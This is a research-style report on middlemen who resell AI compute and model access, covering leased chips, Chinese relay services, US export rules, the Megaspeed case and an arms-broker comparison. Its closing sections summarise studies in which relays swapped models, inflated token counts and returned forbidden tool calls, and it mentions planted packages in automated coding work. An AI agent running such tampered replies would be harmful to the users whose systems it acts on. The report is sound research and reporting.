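# Regulating Intermediaries That Resell Access to AI Computing Power and Models

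## The middlemen and the restrictions they can get round

An AI intermediary is a firm or person that arranges or resells access to computing power or AI models that someone else made or owns. Much of this trade is ordinary, but it worries governments and some AI developers because part of it serves customers excluded by US export law or the developers' own terms, above all companies and programmers in China. Since the 1990s, states have regulated arms brokers, who arrange weapons deals between other people and often never handle the weapons. These laws offer a precedent for AI, though how well it fits depends on what AI intermediaries sell.

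### Two sales

In 2025 a Singapore company named Spring rented 2,304 Nvidia B200s, then among the most powerful AI chips on the market, from the British AI cloud company Nscale at its data centre in Glomfjord, Norway. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) compares Nscale's stock-market filings with Financial Times reporting that Spring is a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The contract brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's $33 million revenue for the year, yet Nscale did not name the customer in its prospectus. Spring's name appears only in a loan agreement among the supporting documents.

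Spring paid for time on machines. The chips stay in Norway, and the customer's engineers log in over a network to run their own software, which can include training a new AI model. When the lease ends, Nscale still has the chips and the customer keeps whatever it built on them.

The other kind of sale is far smaller. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a package listed on a price-comparison site for Chinese sellers of AI access. It cost 425 yuan, about $60, and bought usage of Claude, a model from the American developer Anthropic, that would have cost $3,333 at Anthropic's official price. The buyer of such a package receives a web address and a key, and changes one setting so that a program sends its requests to the seller's server instead of Anthropic's (Qian, 2026, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*). The seller forwards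 each request as if it were the seller's own, passes back the answer, and takes payment through WeChat or Alipay. The buyer never holds a copy of the model, usually doesn't see the account behind it, and has no sure way of checking that the answers came from Claude.

A lease supplies computing power that a laboratory can use to make its own model, while a resold account gives access to a finished one. The two products come from different companies and fall under different rules.

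### Five kinds of intermediary

A compute reseller rents chips in a data centre owned by a company like Nscale and resells the time. Nscale is not quite a reseller, since it financed its Glomfjord chips with a $105 million loan, but the two look alike to customers. Anyone trying to find out who is using the chips has to trace an extra contract for each reseller, and there may be several in a row.

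A compute marketplace is a platform that matches owners of spare AI chips with people who want to rent them and handles the payment. It does not need to own or rent any chips itself.

Resellers of finished models sell access through an API, the interface a program uses to send requests to a model and get answers, and they charge by usage. An API aggregator is an openly operating business that offers many developers' models through one account and one interface. The best-known Western example is OpenRouter. According to Qian, such firms charge standard rates under transparent agreements with the developers, and they exist to save programmers from managing a dozen separate accounts.

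A relay service looks the same on a screen but is unauthorised. It forwards requests to a model through accounts that it controls, for customers whom the developer would not accept. In China people call it a "transfer station" (中转站). An occupant of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were in this business (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) reports that such sellers advertise openly on the code-sharing site GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram.

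Aggregators and relays differ little technically. Almost every relay that Lenhard examined ran on one of two free programs, one-api and new-api, which plenty of law-abiding companies also use to share their own accounts among staff. An aggregator differs from a relay in having the developer's permission, which a customer cannot see. Chinese usage blurs the distinction further. Wallstreetcn's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利* (roughly, "Reselling tokens: how lucrative is the hidden transfer-station business?") uses the same word for small operators who split a single subscription among 20 people and for two well-publicised ventures by known entrepreneurs. These are B.AI, which the cryptocurrency founder Justin Sun launched in May 2026 with the promise of Claude, GPT, Gemini and the Chinese models on one key, and Easyrouter, from Fu Sheng of the software company Cheetah, which offers more than 40 models.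 Both present themselves as aggregators, but whether they are depends on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to.

Labels mislead in the other direction too, since a seller called a "token broker" may be running a relay. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes brokers who buy unused AI credits from start-ups and resell them. A token is the small unit of text by which developers charge. One broker claimed to have an account that could spend $100,000 a day, and offered Lenhard the address of a server to send requests to instead of the keys to an account, which is how a relay works.

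The fifth kind is the agent, who only introduces a buyer to a seller and takes a commission. Wallstreetcn reports that relay operators in China recruit agents to find customers and typically let them keep 20 to 40 per cent. Many of these agents first deposit money with the relay and then sell from that balance, which makes them small resellers too. An agent who only makes introductions could find a laboratory a data centre in Norway or a student a cheap Claude key without ever holding a chip, an account or a password.

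Little policy research has focused on these middlemen. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use large cloud companies as "intermediaries" that would keep records, verify customers and cut off rule-breakers on the state's behalf. It focused on firms that own and operate data centres and set aside services that sell access to ready-made models, though it allowed that the same tools might help there. This scope leaves out most of the five kinds of middleman above. The paper also uses "intermediary" for a company that stands between the regulator and the AI company, whereas a reseller or relay stands between the supplier and the customer.

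### Export law and the developers' terms

The lease and the resold account run up against two separate restrictions, which press reports often merge into one.

US export law started with chips as physical goods. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of chips and other goods with both civil and military uses, has widened its licence requirements for advanced AI chips in steps. BIS can grant these licences, and in January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the firm itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip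 Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether the rules had ever had a gap to close.

The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the different treatment of renting to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that export rules do not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS repeated the view in 2014. Spring could therefore rent in Norway what its parent could not buy in China, and the Financial Times reported the arrangement as legal. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls this a loophole and points to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling remote access to Chinese firms.

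Since 19 November 2026 a new BIS rule has required a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides large volumes of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. BIS (2026) presented this as aligning remote access with the controls on physical shipment. However, the licence is still for the chips, and the rule does not cover smaller volumes of rented time. The legality of older leases is not fully settled. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about them in the new rule "significant but contestable".

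Access to closed models such as Claude and GPT, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, has a different legal status. BIS has long held, in several advisory opinions, that no export takes place when a company runs software on a US server and lets foreigners use it remotely, provided that they cannot download it and receive no code, software licence key or controlled technology. That is a fair description of how customers use Claude, since they send and receive text while the model stays on the server.

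BIS once planned to control models directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a category, 4E091, for certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category. Even if BIS had enforced it, 4E091 would not have covered API access, because it applied to the weights themselves, which API customers never receive.

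As of December 2026, an American developer needs no export licence to let an ordinary company in Shanghai send requests to its model. Sanctions still bar Americans from serving people and companies on the Treasury's blocked list, and export rules still bar them from supporting certain military and weapons programmes abroad, but neither bans Chinese users as such.

The developers impose that ban. Anthropic leaves China off its list of supported countries. Qian notes that on 5 September 2025 it also excluded any entity in which companies from unsupported regions directly or indirectly own more than half, wherever the entity operates. Anthropic enforces this through phone numbers, foreign credit cards and, since April 2026, identity checks on some users. It usually closes the accounts of violators.

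Some published accounts therefore need correcting. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that Claude is "officially blocked" in China, which suggests a government ban. The subtitle of the article by Dagher, Xiao and Feldman says resellers "illegally" sell access to American models, though the article's opening paragraph correctly says that the American companies ban the use of their models in China. The word "illegally" has some basis, but largely in Chinese law. China requires providers of AI services to file with the authorities and pass a security assessment, so an unfiled relay breaks Chinese rules, and Wallstreetcn reports that police have detained at least one operator. A relay that pays for its accounts with stolen credit cards also commits fraud, whoever its customers are. None of this makes it a breach of US export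 law for a programmer in China to use Claude.

Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary, shows how much the two restrictions can differ. Anthropic's ownership rule bars Spring's Singapore office from buying Claude access, although no general export rule does. Before November 2026, Spring could rent thousands of Nvidia's best chips, although a supplier would have needed a licence to sell it even one.

Who can be held to a restriction also depends on its source. BIS can pursue people who break its regulations whether or not they agreed to them, while Anthropic's terms bind only those who accepted them. A relay operator who opens accounts has accepted the terms and breaks them with each sale. An agent who steers customers to that relay for a commission may never have dealt with Anthropic, and so would not be bound by its terms.

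### The arms broker

Export officials faced the same difficulty with weapons. An arms broker brings together buyers, sellers, transporters, financiers and insurers to make a deal. *Targeting the Middlemen* (2004), a study by the Small Arms Survey research project, distinguishes mediation, the core of the job, from associated services such as transport and finance. Governments use brokers for lawful purchases, but United Nations investigators also found brokers at the centre of deliveries to embargoed countries, including Angola, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

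Lawmakers wrote export laws for importers and exporters, who own goods and move them over a border, so those laws did not cover arms brokers. Many brokers never acquire the weapons they deal in. They work through phone calls, contracts and introductions, and few national arms laws treated this as a separate activity. By 2004 only 25 states had explicit rules on brokering. Often the weapons also never entered the country where the broker worked, so even a state with such rules might be unable to apply them.

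One case shows the second problem. In November 2001 the *Otterloo*, a Panamanian-registered ship, delivered 3,117 AK-47 rifles and 5 million rounds of ammunition to the Colombian port of Turbo for the AUC, a paramilitary group. The rifles had belonged to Nicaragua's armed forces. Shimon Yelinek, an Israeli broker, had bought them with a false purchase order from the Panamanian police and helped to arrange the shipping. Panama arrested Yelinek a year later. In August 2003 a Panamanian court dismissed the charges for lack of jurisdiction, because the rifles were loaded in Nicaragua and unloaded in Colombia. Prosecutors appealed.

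AI intermediaries closely resemble arms brokers in both respects. A relay in Beijing owns no model, and an agent owns nothing it sells. Sellers, accounts, servers and customers can each be in a different country. The comparison is weaker after the sale. A rifle works for decades, whoever holds it, whereas a data centre can end a lease and a developer can close an account the same day. But a shipment of rifles needs a ship, a cargo manifest and a landing permit, which the Small Arms Survey regarded as the best chance of catching an illicit deal. A request to Claude does not go through customs, and according to Qian, a relay that loses an account can be running on a new one within hours.

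States have used several legal tools to regulate brokers. One is registration, a duty to enrol with an authority before doing a given kind of business. The state learns who is in the trade, but registration alone does not approve any deal. China's filing duty for AI services works in much the same way, though Qian finds that most relays ignore it and go unpunished unless they grow large.

A transaction licence is official permission for one deal or course of supply. The authority looks at the goods, the buyer and the purpose, and can refuse. BIS requires this type of licence for chips.

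Extraterritorial reach is a state's application of its law to conduct outside its territory. A state can base it on the person, for instance by forbidding its citizens to broker arms wherever they live, or on the goods. Panama's court found no such basis for trying Yelinek. BIS bases its reach on the goods, and its November 2026 rule covers a chip that changes hands inside a foreign country, even if its current holder had no part in the original export. The buyer of a resold Claude account receives no American object that such a rule could cover. To punish the seller, a state has to find another link, such as the seller's nationality, the American servers that answered the requests, or the bank that moved the money.

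## How restricted firms rent AI computing power abroad

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best processors without a licence have leased them abroad, often from an intermediary. The best-documented intermediary is Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents out Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Reuters read 110 of its internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The resulting report, AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), lets readers follow a rental most of the way from the chip to the user.

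### From the chip to the login

Nvidia's chips usually reach a data centre inside servers that another company has built. Megaspeed bought some of its servers from Aivres Systems, a California manufacturer with ownership ties to Inspur, a large Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023. The server maker knows who is paying for the servers and where they are going, but Nvidia may know less because it sells to the server maker. Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a seller's control ends with this first sale. After that, the new owner can use the chips for anything or let anyone else use them.

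The owner then needs a building with enough power and cooling, which often belongs to someone else. DayOne Data Centers hosted Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, until it ended the relationship, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Such a landlord knows its tenant's name and electricity use but normally can't log in to the tenant's machines. Malaysian law gave such landlords little reason to find out more. According to Fortune (2025), the country's trade ministry said in June 2025 that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods there and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions", though it added that nobody was allowed to circumvent export controls.

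The company that holds the chips isn't always the one that sells time on them. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists about $300 million of cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's own Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. An auditor who traced one of these contracts would find another Megaspeed subsidiary and would still have to identify the customer.

The operator then leases the chips to an outside customer. Megaspeed's largest recorded deals were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Spring, the ByteDance subsidiary that leased chips from Nscale in Norway, is also a Singapore company. An operator that checks only where these customers are registered will miss their Chinese parents. It can still identify the user at this stage by checking who owns the customer, but US export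 rules did not require that check until November 2026.

Investigators are most likely to lose track of who is using the computing power when it is subleased. The customer can sublease its capacity to another company, which can sublease it again, and each firm knows only the parties to its own contracts. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, cite reports that actors linked to China have hidden behind intermediaries in countries with permissive cloud rules. Reuters likewise found nothing in Megaspeed's records about who finally used the computing power, or whether Chinese firms logged in to it. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so Apex's capacity could have served Alibaba's own engineers or clients several contracts away.

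When a customer rents chips, the operator's billing system records the account, the type and number of chips, and the hours used. These records can reveal the scale of a project. In an analysis published in Welch (2024), *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, the policy researcher Tim Fist observed that a customer using 20,000 linked Nvidia H100 chips is probably not just hosting a small website. Billing records are much less reliable for identifying who is behind the account because, as Fist also noted, anyone who can afford a training run of that size can afford shell companies, false identification and a disguised internet address.

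### Why renting was lawful

In October 2008 someone asked BIS how export rules applied to companies that let customers run programs on pooled machines over the internet. BIS (2009) replied in January that the rules did not cover the service. The rules apply to shipping or transmitting commodities, software or technology, and a provider of computing capacity does neither. However, sending the customer controlled software or non-public technical manuals would be an export.

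The letter's other answers gave providers even more freedom. BIS said that a provider need not ask about a customer's nationality and does not become the exporter of what the customer produces on the machines and takes home. The foreign customer could not be the exporter either, because the regulations defined an exporter as a person in the United States. By this reasoning, if a foreign customer trained an AI model on rented American machines and downloaded it in China, the model would be exported, but it seems that no one would count as the exporter.

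BIS already had one restriction on remote use. Some American computers had been exported under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or over a network. The enquirer argued that a cloud spreads each customer's work over many machines, so nobody could tell which customer was using which machine. BIS agreed, and held that the restriction did not apply where a provider could not tell which individual systems a user was accessing. That argument fits the pooled services of 2009 much better than it fits Spring's lease of identical chips in a single data centre. BIS also warned in its letter that different facts could lead to different obligations.

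BIS applied the same reasoning in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which covers online shops whose customers use software on a server without downloading it. It found that this involves no export of software, though it might involve an export of technology. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing for cloud companies, counted this as BIS's third opinion in the series and thought it completed the agency's guidance on how these companies could lawfully serve customers abroad. Neither the 2009 letter nor the 2014 one addressed a customer who rents thousands of AI chips to train a model.

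The 2009 letter reminded American providers that they still needed a licence for any service, including computing, that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Awareness of a high probability that a service would do so counted as knowledge. But the enquirer had told BIS that providers could not see what programs their customers ran, and such providers would seldom know enough for the rule to apply.

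Heim and Egan described this gap to BIS in December 2023 and advised against closing it outright. A cloud provider can meter a customer's use and cut it off at any moment, which nobody can do with a chip already sold. Heim and Egan feared that a ban would take business from American providers and send Chinese customers to less regulated countries. Nvidia also defended overseas rentals as a way to keep the United States in the lead, according to the Thai newspaper Thairath. In January 2024, 480 days after the first chip controls by Welch's count, BIS proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and require foreign resellers to do the same. Two years later, Tang and Tran still found no dedicated regime for cloud services, though the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring them under export law.

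Heim and Egan's case for leaving the rental market open was strongest for American providers, because the US government could obtain their records and make them cut off access. Spring rented from a British company and Apex from a Singaporean one, although no ban had pushed them to use non-American providers. BIS changed course in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which covers both direct and indirect supply to Chinese companies. Operators that already served these companies in volume got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

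### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Late that year its owner transferred it to another Singapore company, Swiftdata, and in November Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. It has three subsidiaries in Malaysia and one each in Thailand, Indonesia, Australia and the United States.

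According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 into possible export violations and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the firm and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 for possible false declarations in buying servers, an offence that concerns the purchase of the machines and not their rental. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and as of late November 2026 no authority had found that it broke the rules.

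Press reports give very different sums for its business, partly because the sums measure different things. Tom's Hardware summarizes a New York Times investigation from October 2025, Thairath summarizes Bloomberg's work with customs data, and AsiaOne and The Straits Times carry Reuters reports.

| What the figure counts | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia processors that Megaspeed allegedly helped China to obtain | $2 billion | Tom's Hardware |
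| Nvidia chips imported into Malaysia and Indonesia, 2023 to November 2025 | at least $4.6 billion (about 136,000 chips) | Thairath |
| Apex's advance payments to Megaspeed and other firms for capacity in Southeast Asia | about $4.2 billion | AsiaOne |
| Contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in Megaspeed's records, 2024 and 2025 | about $13.3 billion | The Straits Times |

The largest figure is the least useful because it combines equipment orders with customer deposits, loans and deals inside the group, so it may count the same machine more than once. The customs figure is the best guide to how much hardware Megaspeed had.

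The records list a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems, and an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. Each works out at about $3.45 million per system, which suggests that Apex's deposit was roughly the price of the machines. On paper Apex was not buying them, since both entries amended an existing agreement to supply computing power. But Speedmatrix also pledged its entire business to Apex as collateral, the Financial Times reported. At the end of 2024, Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit, about $2.2 billion.

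A person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that prepayments like this are common between data-centre firms and their customers. Even so, a customer that prepays about the price of the hardware and takes security over the company holding it has come close to buying the hardware. This matters because US rules have, since 2023, restricted shipments of chips acquired on a Chinese company's behalf. If Megaspeed bought the machines for itself and then rented them out, the 2009 opinion protected the rental, but if it bought them for Alibaba, the original shipment may have needed a licence.

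Some investigators suspected that chips had gone on to China itself. Inspectors reportedly found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates, which is odd because Megaspeed earns its money by running them, although crates can wait a long time for a data centre to be ready. New York Times reporters found two employees in the Singapore office who did not know what the company did. Reuters found no sign in the contract records that hardware had reached China, and at the time of the Times report Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties.

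On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex, Swiftdata and Megaspeed's Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The next day CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Malaysia had advised data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. In June 2025 Malaysia had left those decisions to the operators.

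### How much capacity, and what it is worth

Published figures cover only part of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and their quality is uneven. BIS did not quantify this trade when it announced its November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

Spring's 2,304 chips are the most reliable figure because it comes from Nscale's own filings. Apex's deals were much larger. The two entries cover about 76,000 chips, or 33 times Spring's lease, if each system was one of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, as the price suggests. However, those are orders and deposits, not deliveries. Megaspeed stopped buying in July 2025 and, according to Tom's Hardware, gave up plans for another $3.2 billion of Nvidia systems. The 136,000 chips in the customs data are closer to an upper limit on what the company could have rented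 out by late 2025, and nobody has published the share that went to Chinese customers.

A much larger estimate covers chips that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought for themselves. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia*, cites a Reuters source in the chip supply chain who said they bought hundreds of thousands in the year or so before BIS issued guidance on such subsidiaries in May 2026. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it counts purchases, not rentals, though the difference matters little to engineers who log in from China. The guidance let data centres keep running the chips they already had.

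These numbers can't be added together, because some chips may be counted in more than one, but they can be compared with China's own production. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that US licensing policy would let Chinese buyers import just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Chinese output would then be below half a million, and Megaspeed's imports alone would equal more than a quarter of that. Over half of those imports were Blackwells, which are better than the H200 and which the policy does not let Chinese buyers import. If even half of the chips in these reports served Chinese companies, overseas capacity added substantially to what they had at home.

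Alibaba evidently valued rented capacity highly, since Apex paid $4.2 billion in advance and its agreements with Megaspeed run to 2028. Renting has drawbacks that the chip counts don't show. Tang and Tran note that owning hardware can be cheaper and is less exposed to policy changes, and the events of November 2026 supported the second point. Not all of the rented capacity goes into frontier models, either. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos a person sees, and companies like Alibaba and ByteDance need many chips for them.

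### Compute marketplaces

None of the arrangements above went through a compute marketplace, but this is only weak evidence that Chinese companies avoid marketplaces. Spring came to light through a stock-market filing, and Megaspeed through customs data, company registers and internal contracts. Renting a few dozen chips for a week leaves no such records.

There is also little public evidence on what marketplaces check. Under the 2009 opinion, providers of computing capacity need not ask about nationality, and the November 2026 rule applies only to large volumes, so platforms handling small rentals have largely been free to decide how much to ask. They have a commercial reason to make sure that a customer can pay, but confirming that does not establish who owns the customer.

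The main reason a Chinese laboratory would prefer a firm like Megaspeed to a marketplace is probably that the firm can supply more chips in one place. Developers normally train a large model on chips joined by one very fast network, so a thousand chips scattered among fifty owners are far less useful for training than a thousand in one hall. A laboratory that trains a large model through a marketplace is therefore limited in practice to the largest block that a single owner lists. Scattered chips are more useful for work that divides easily, such as running a finished model for many users or testing many small variants.

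Customers might be able to split some large jobs too. Members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo considered a customer who splits a sensitive workload across about ten clusters, and concluded that any monitoring threshold would have to be about ten times lower to catch it. The group gave no case of a Chinese company doing this. Marketplaces would make such splitting easy, because one customer can rent from many owners who don't know each other. In 2023, Heim and Egan proposed that providers share information on customers nearing a threshold, to reveal when the same customer was renting heavily elsewhere. A marketplace that collects payment for all the owners on it already has that information for its own platform.

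## How relay services and aggregators supply closed models

People in China who want to use Claude or GPT need an account that the developer will accept, and a trade has grown up to supply them with access.

### From account to buyer

Most people in this trade do only one job, and Lenhard and Qian describe much the same supply chain. Some merchants register accounts in bulk, while others sell payment cards, supply phone numbers or find people willing to go through an identity check. Another firm pools hundreds of these accounts behind one interface. A relay then sells access to the pool, with prices in yuan, invoices and a customer-support group on WeChat. Many operators run both the pool and the relay. Qian argues that the division of labour makes the trade hard to shut down, because the account merchants and customers remain after a developer closes one relay's accounts.

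Merchants get cheap accounts by collecting the free credit that developers give new users, buying other customers' unused allowances, or exploiting student and corporate discounts. They also split flat-rate subscriptions among several people. Anthropic's $200 plan, for example, gives a heavy user Claude usage that would cost far more than $200 at pay-as-you-go prices, and a relay can sell the extra usage. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats tactics like these as a grey area that may be technically legal.

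Other accounts come from crime. Some merchants pay with stolen cards or cancel the payment once they have used up the credit. Thieves also take over other companies' accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen account credentials and victims who face cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lenhard adds that some relays pass their customers' requests through other firms' poorly protected support chatbots. Nobody has measured how much of the supply is criminal.

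A buyer can start at a comparison site that ranks relays by price and uptime. The GitHub page of sub2api, a free program that turns subscriptions into API access, lists 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 relays and two account sellers, according to Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. Relay customers include students, professors, start-ups, software companies and some larger buyers who collect the answers to train other models. Some customers pay in cryptocurrency, which Chainalysis examines in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026).

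### Prices and the number of relays

Qian puts the usual price at one yuan, about 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of official usage. Lenhard compared 49 relays with the developers' price lists and found median discounts of 94.1 to 97.8 per cent at the ten cheapest. The 425-yuan Claude package works out at 0.13 yuan, or less than two cents, per dollar of official usage, though Lenhard's article mistakenly gives the rate as $0.13. More reputable relays charge more. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes $7.50 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 at the most reputable relays, against $4.20 for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The post argues that competition from relays is one reason why Chinese developers charge so little for their own models.

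The evidence for the trade's total value is much weaker than the evidence for its discounts, which anyone can check by comparing price lists. The claim that the trade is worth billions of yuan comes from one user of a Chinese forum, whom Lenhard quotes. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, points out that a single thread on that forum was the main source for Lenhard's article.

The best measure of size is a count of servers, but press reports published on the same day in September 2026 gave two different counts, both from the security company Team Cymru. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, reported about 10,800, while Markovic's headline gave 80,000. According to Markovic's article, Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data. Its total later grew to more than 80,000, but its published breakdown by software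 and hosting firm describes the original 10,867.

Neither number is a count of businesses, because one operator can run many servers and, as Cimpanu notes, companies commonly run the same kind of gateway for their own staff. The scan probably also missed many relays, because all but 58 of the first 10,867 it found ran sub2api or its predecessor, Claude Relay Service, whereas almost every relay Lenhard examined ran one-api or new-api. The relays in the scan were spread over 457 networks, and no provider hosted more than about 11 per cent of them, so a regulator who persuaded the largest host to remove its relays would leave nearly nine in ten running.

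Team Cymru looked more closely at 304 relays on American servers. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, roughly 13 per relay. They uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded just over 7. Seventeen relays sent requests straight to Anthropic and uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded. The researchers thought this could fit automated querying on a large scale, but they could not read the requests. The ratio fits ordinary programming at least as well, because a coding assistant sends its files and the earlier conversation again at each step. Someone collecting training data wants long answers, which would increase downloads.

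### Testing what buyers receive

A relay customer who requests Claude receives an answer labeled as Claude's. Two groups of researchers bought access from relays and compared the answers with those from the developers' own APIs.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies unofficial sellers of model access through the scientists who used them. The researchers searched papers from two large AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose public code used a commercial model, 21 of which sent requests to an unofficial seller. They then searched GitHub for those sellers' addresses and found more papers and sellers, for a total of 17 services and 187 papers. Eleven of the services ran on open-source reselling software, mostly one-api and new-api. Fifteen gave no verifiable identity for their operators, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote the paper.

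The group tested three of the 17 sellers between September and December 2025. It bought access to eight models from each, for 24 combinations of seller and model, and checked them with a fingerprinting method that compares replies to a fixed set of prompts with the replies of known models. On test connections where the researchers knew the real model, the method was right 96 per cent of the time. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the replies matched a model other than the one on sale. Two of the three sellers offered a "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. In four of the 11 cases, however, the replies matched a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and the motive is less clear.

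The study's most widely quoted result is that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent on a set of medical exam questions through Google's API but about 37 per cent through each of the three sellers. Qian cites this drop as part of an audit of 17 relays that found widespread swapping, but the researchers tested only three. The result does not show that those sellers swapped models, because the fingerprint for Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct at all three. The researchers suspect that the sellers supplied the real model and cut short its reasoning to save money. The sellers may share a supplier further up the chain, since their scores were almost the same, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

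Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested more sellers but only two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Ten of their 20 relays advertised prices below the official ones, and the other ten charged the same or more. They chose only relays with an English-language site, payment by card or PayPal, and a minimum deposit of $15 or less, and sent all their requests from the United States. This non-random sample leaves out most of the Chinese-language relays with the deepest discounts.

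For each model, the group chose 25 questions that the genuine version answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, and asked each one five times. Seven of the ten cheap relays differed from the official API on at least one model, compared with two of the ten others. If price made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 7 per cent of the time, so the link with price is suggestive at best. Zhang and colleagues had found no link, but with only 24 cases they could easily have missed one. The worst relay got 41 per cent of the Claude questions right, compared with 100 per cent for Anthropic's own API.

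Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairs of relay and model. Nine pairs failed both times, seven failed only once and 19 passed both times. The test can miss partial substitution. When the researchers simulated a relay that answered a quarter of its Astra requests with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, it detected the substitution in only 4 per cent of trials. Failing the test does not prove substitution, because added instructions or a lower reasoning setting would also reduce the score.

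The group also checked whether relays obeyed instructions about tools. A model's reply can tell the customer's program to run a search or a command, and a request can forbid this. Four relays returned a total of 30 forbidden calls, 24 of them from one relay, but no relay did so in the second round. A customer whose program runs returned commands automatically should therefore make the program itself enforce the ban. The researchers also screened 3,332 replies to coding and setup requests for planted packages or commands and found none. But they sent only harmless single requests, and they cite another study that found malicious edits in longer automated work.

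The clearest finding is that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens per request. For one identical question, the official API counted 36 input tokens and three relays counted about 4,400. Either the relays were adding long hidden instructions or they were overstating the count, and a customer cannot tell which. At one of the five, the researchers could read the account balance and confirm that the extra tokens were billed. At all six relays with a readable balance, the charge matched the reported usage to the cent, so a customer who checks the arithmetic on an invoice will find nothing wrong.

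The researchers advise buyers to compare a relay with the official API repeatedly, but many customers use a relay because they cannot get the official account this requires. They can use websites that test relays instead, but Wu and colleagues found that the sites they examined did not publish the data needed to judge their scores. Some sellers now also display badges that read "model verification passed", which Zhang and colleagues regard as unverifiable.

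### What a relay's records can show

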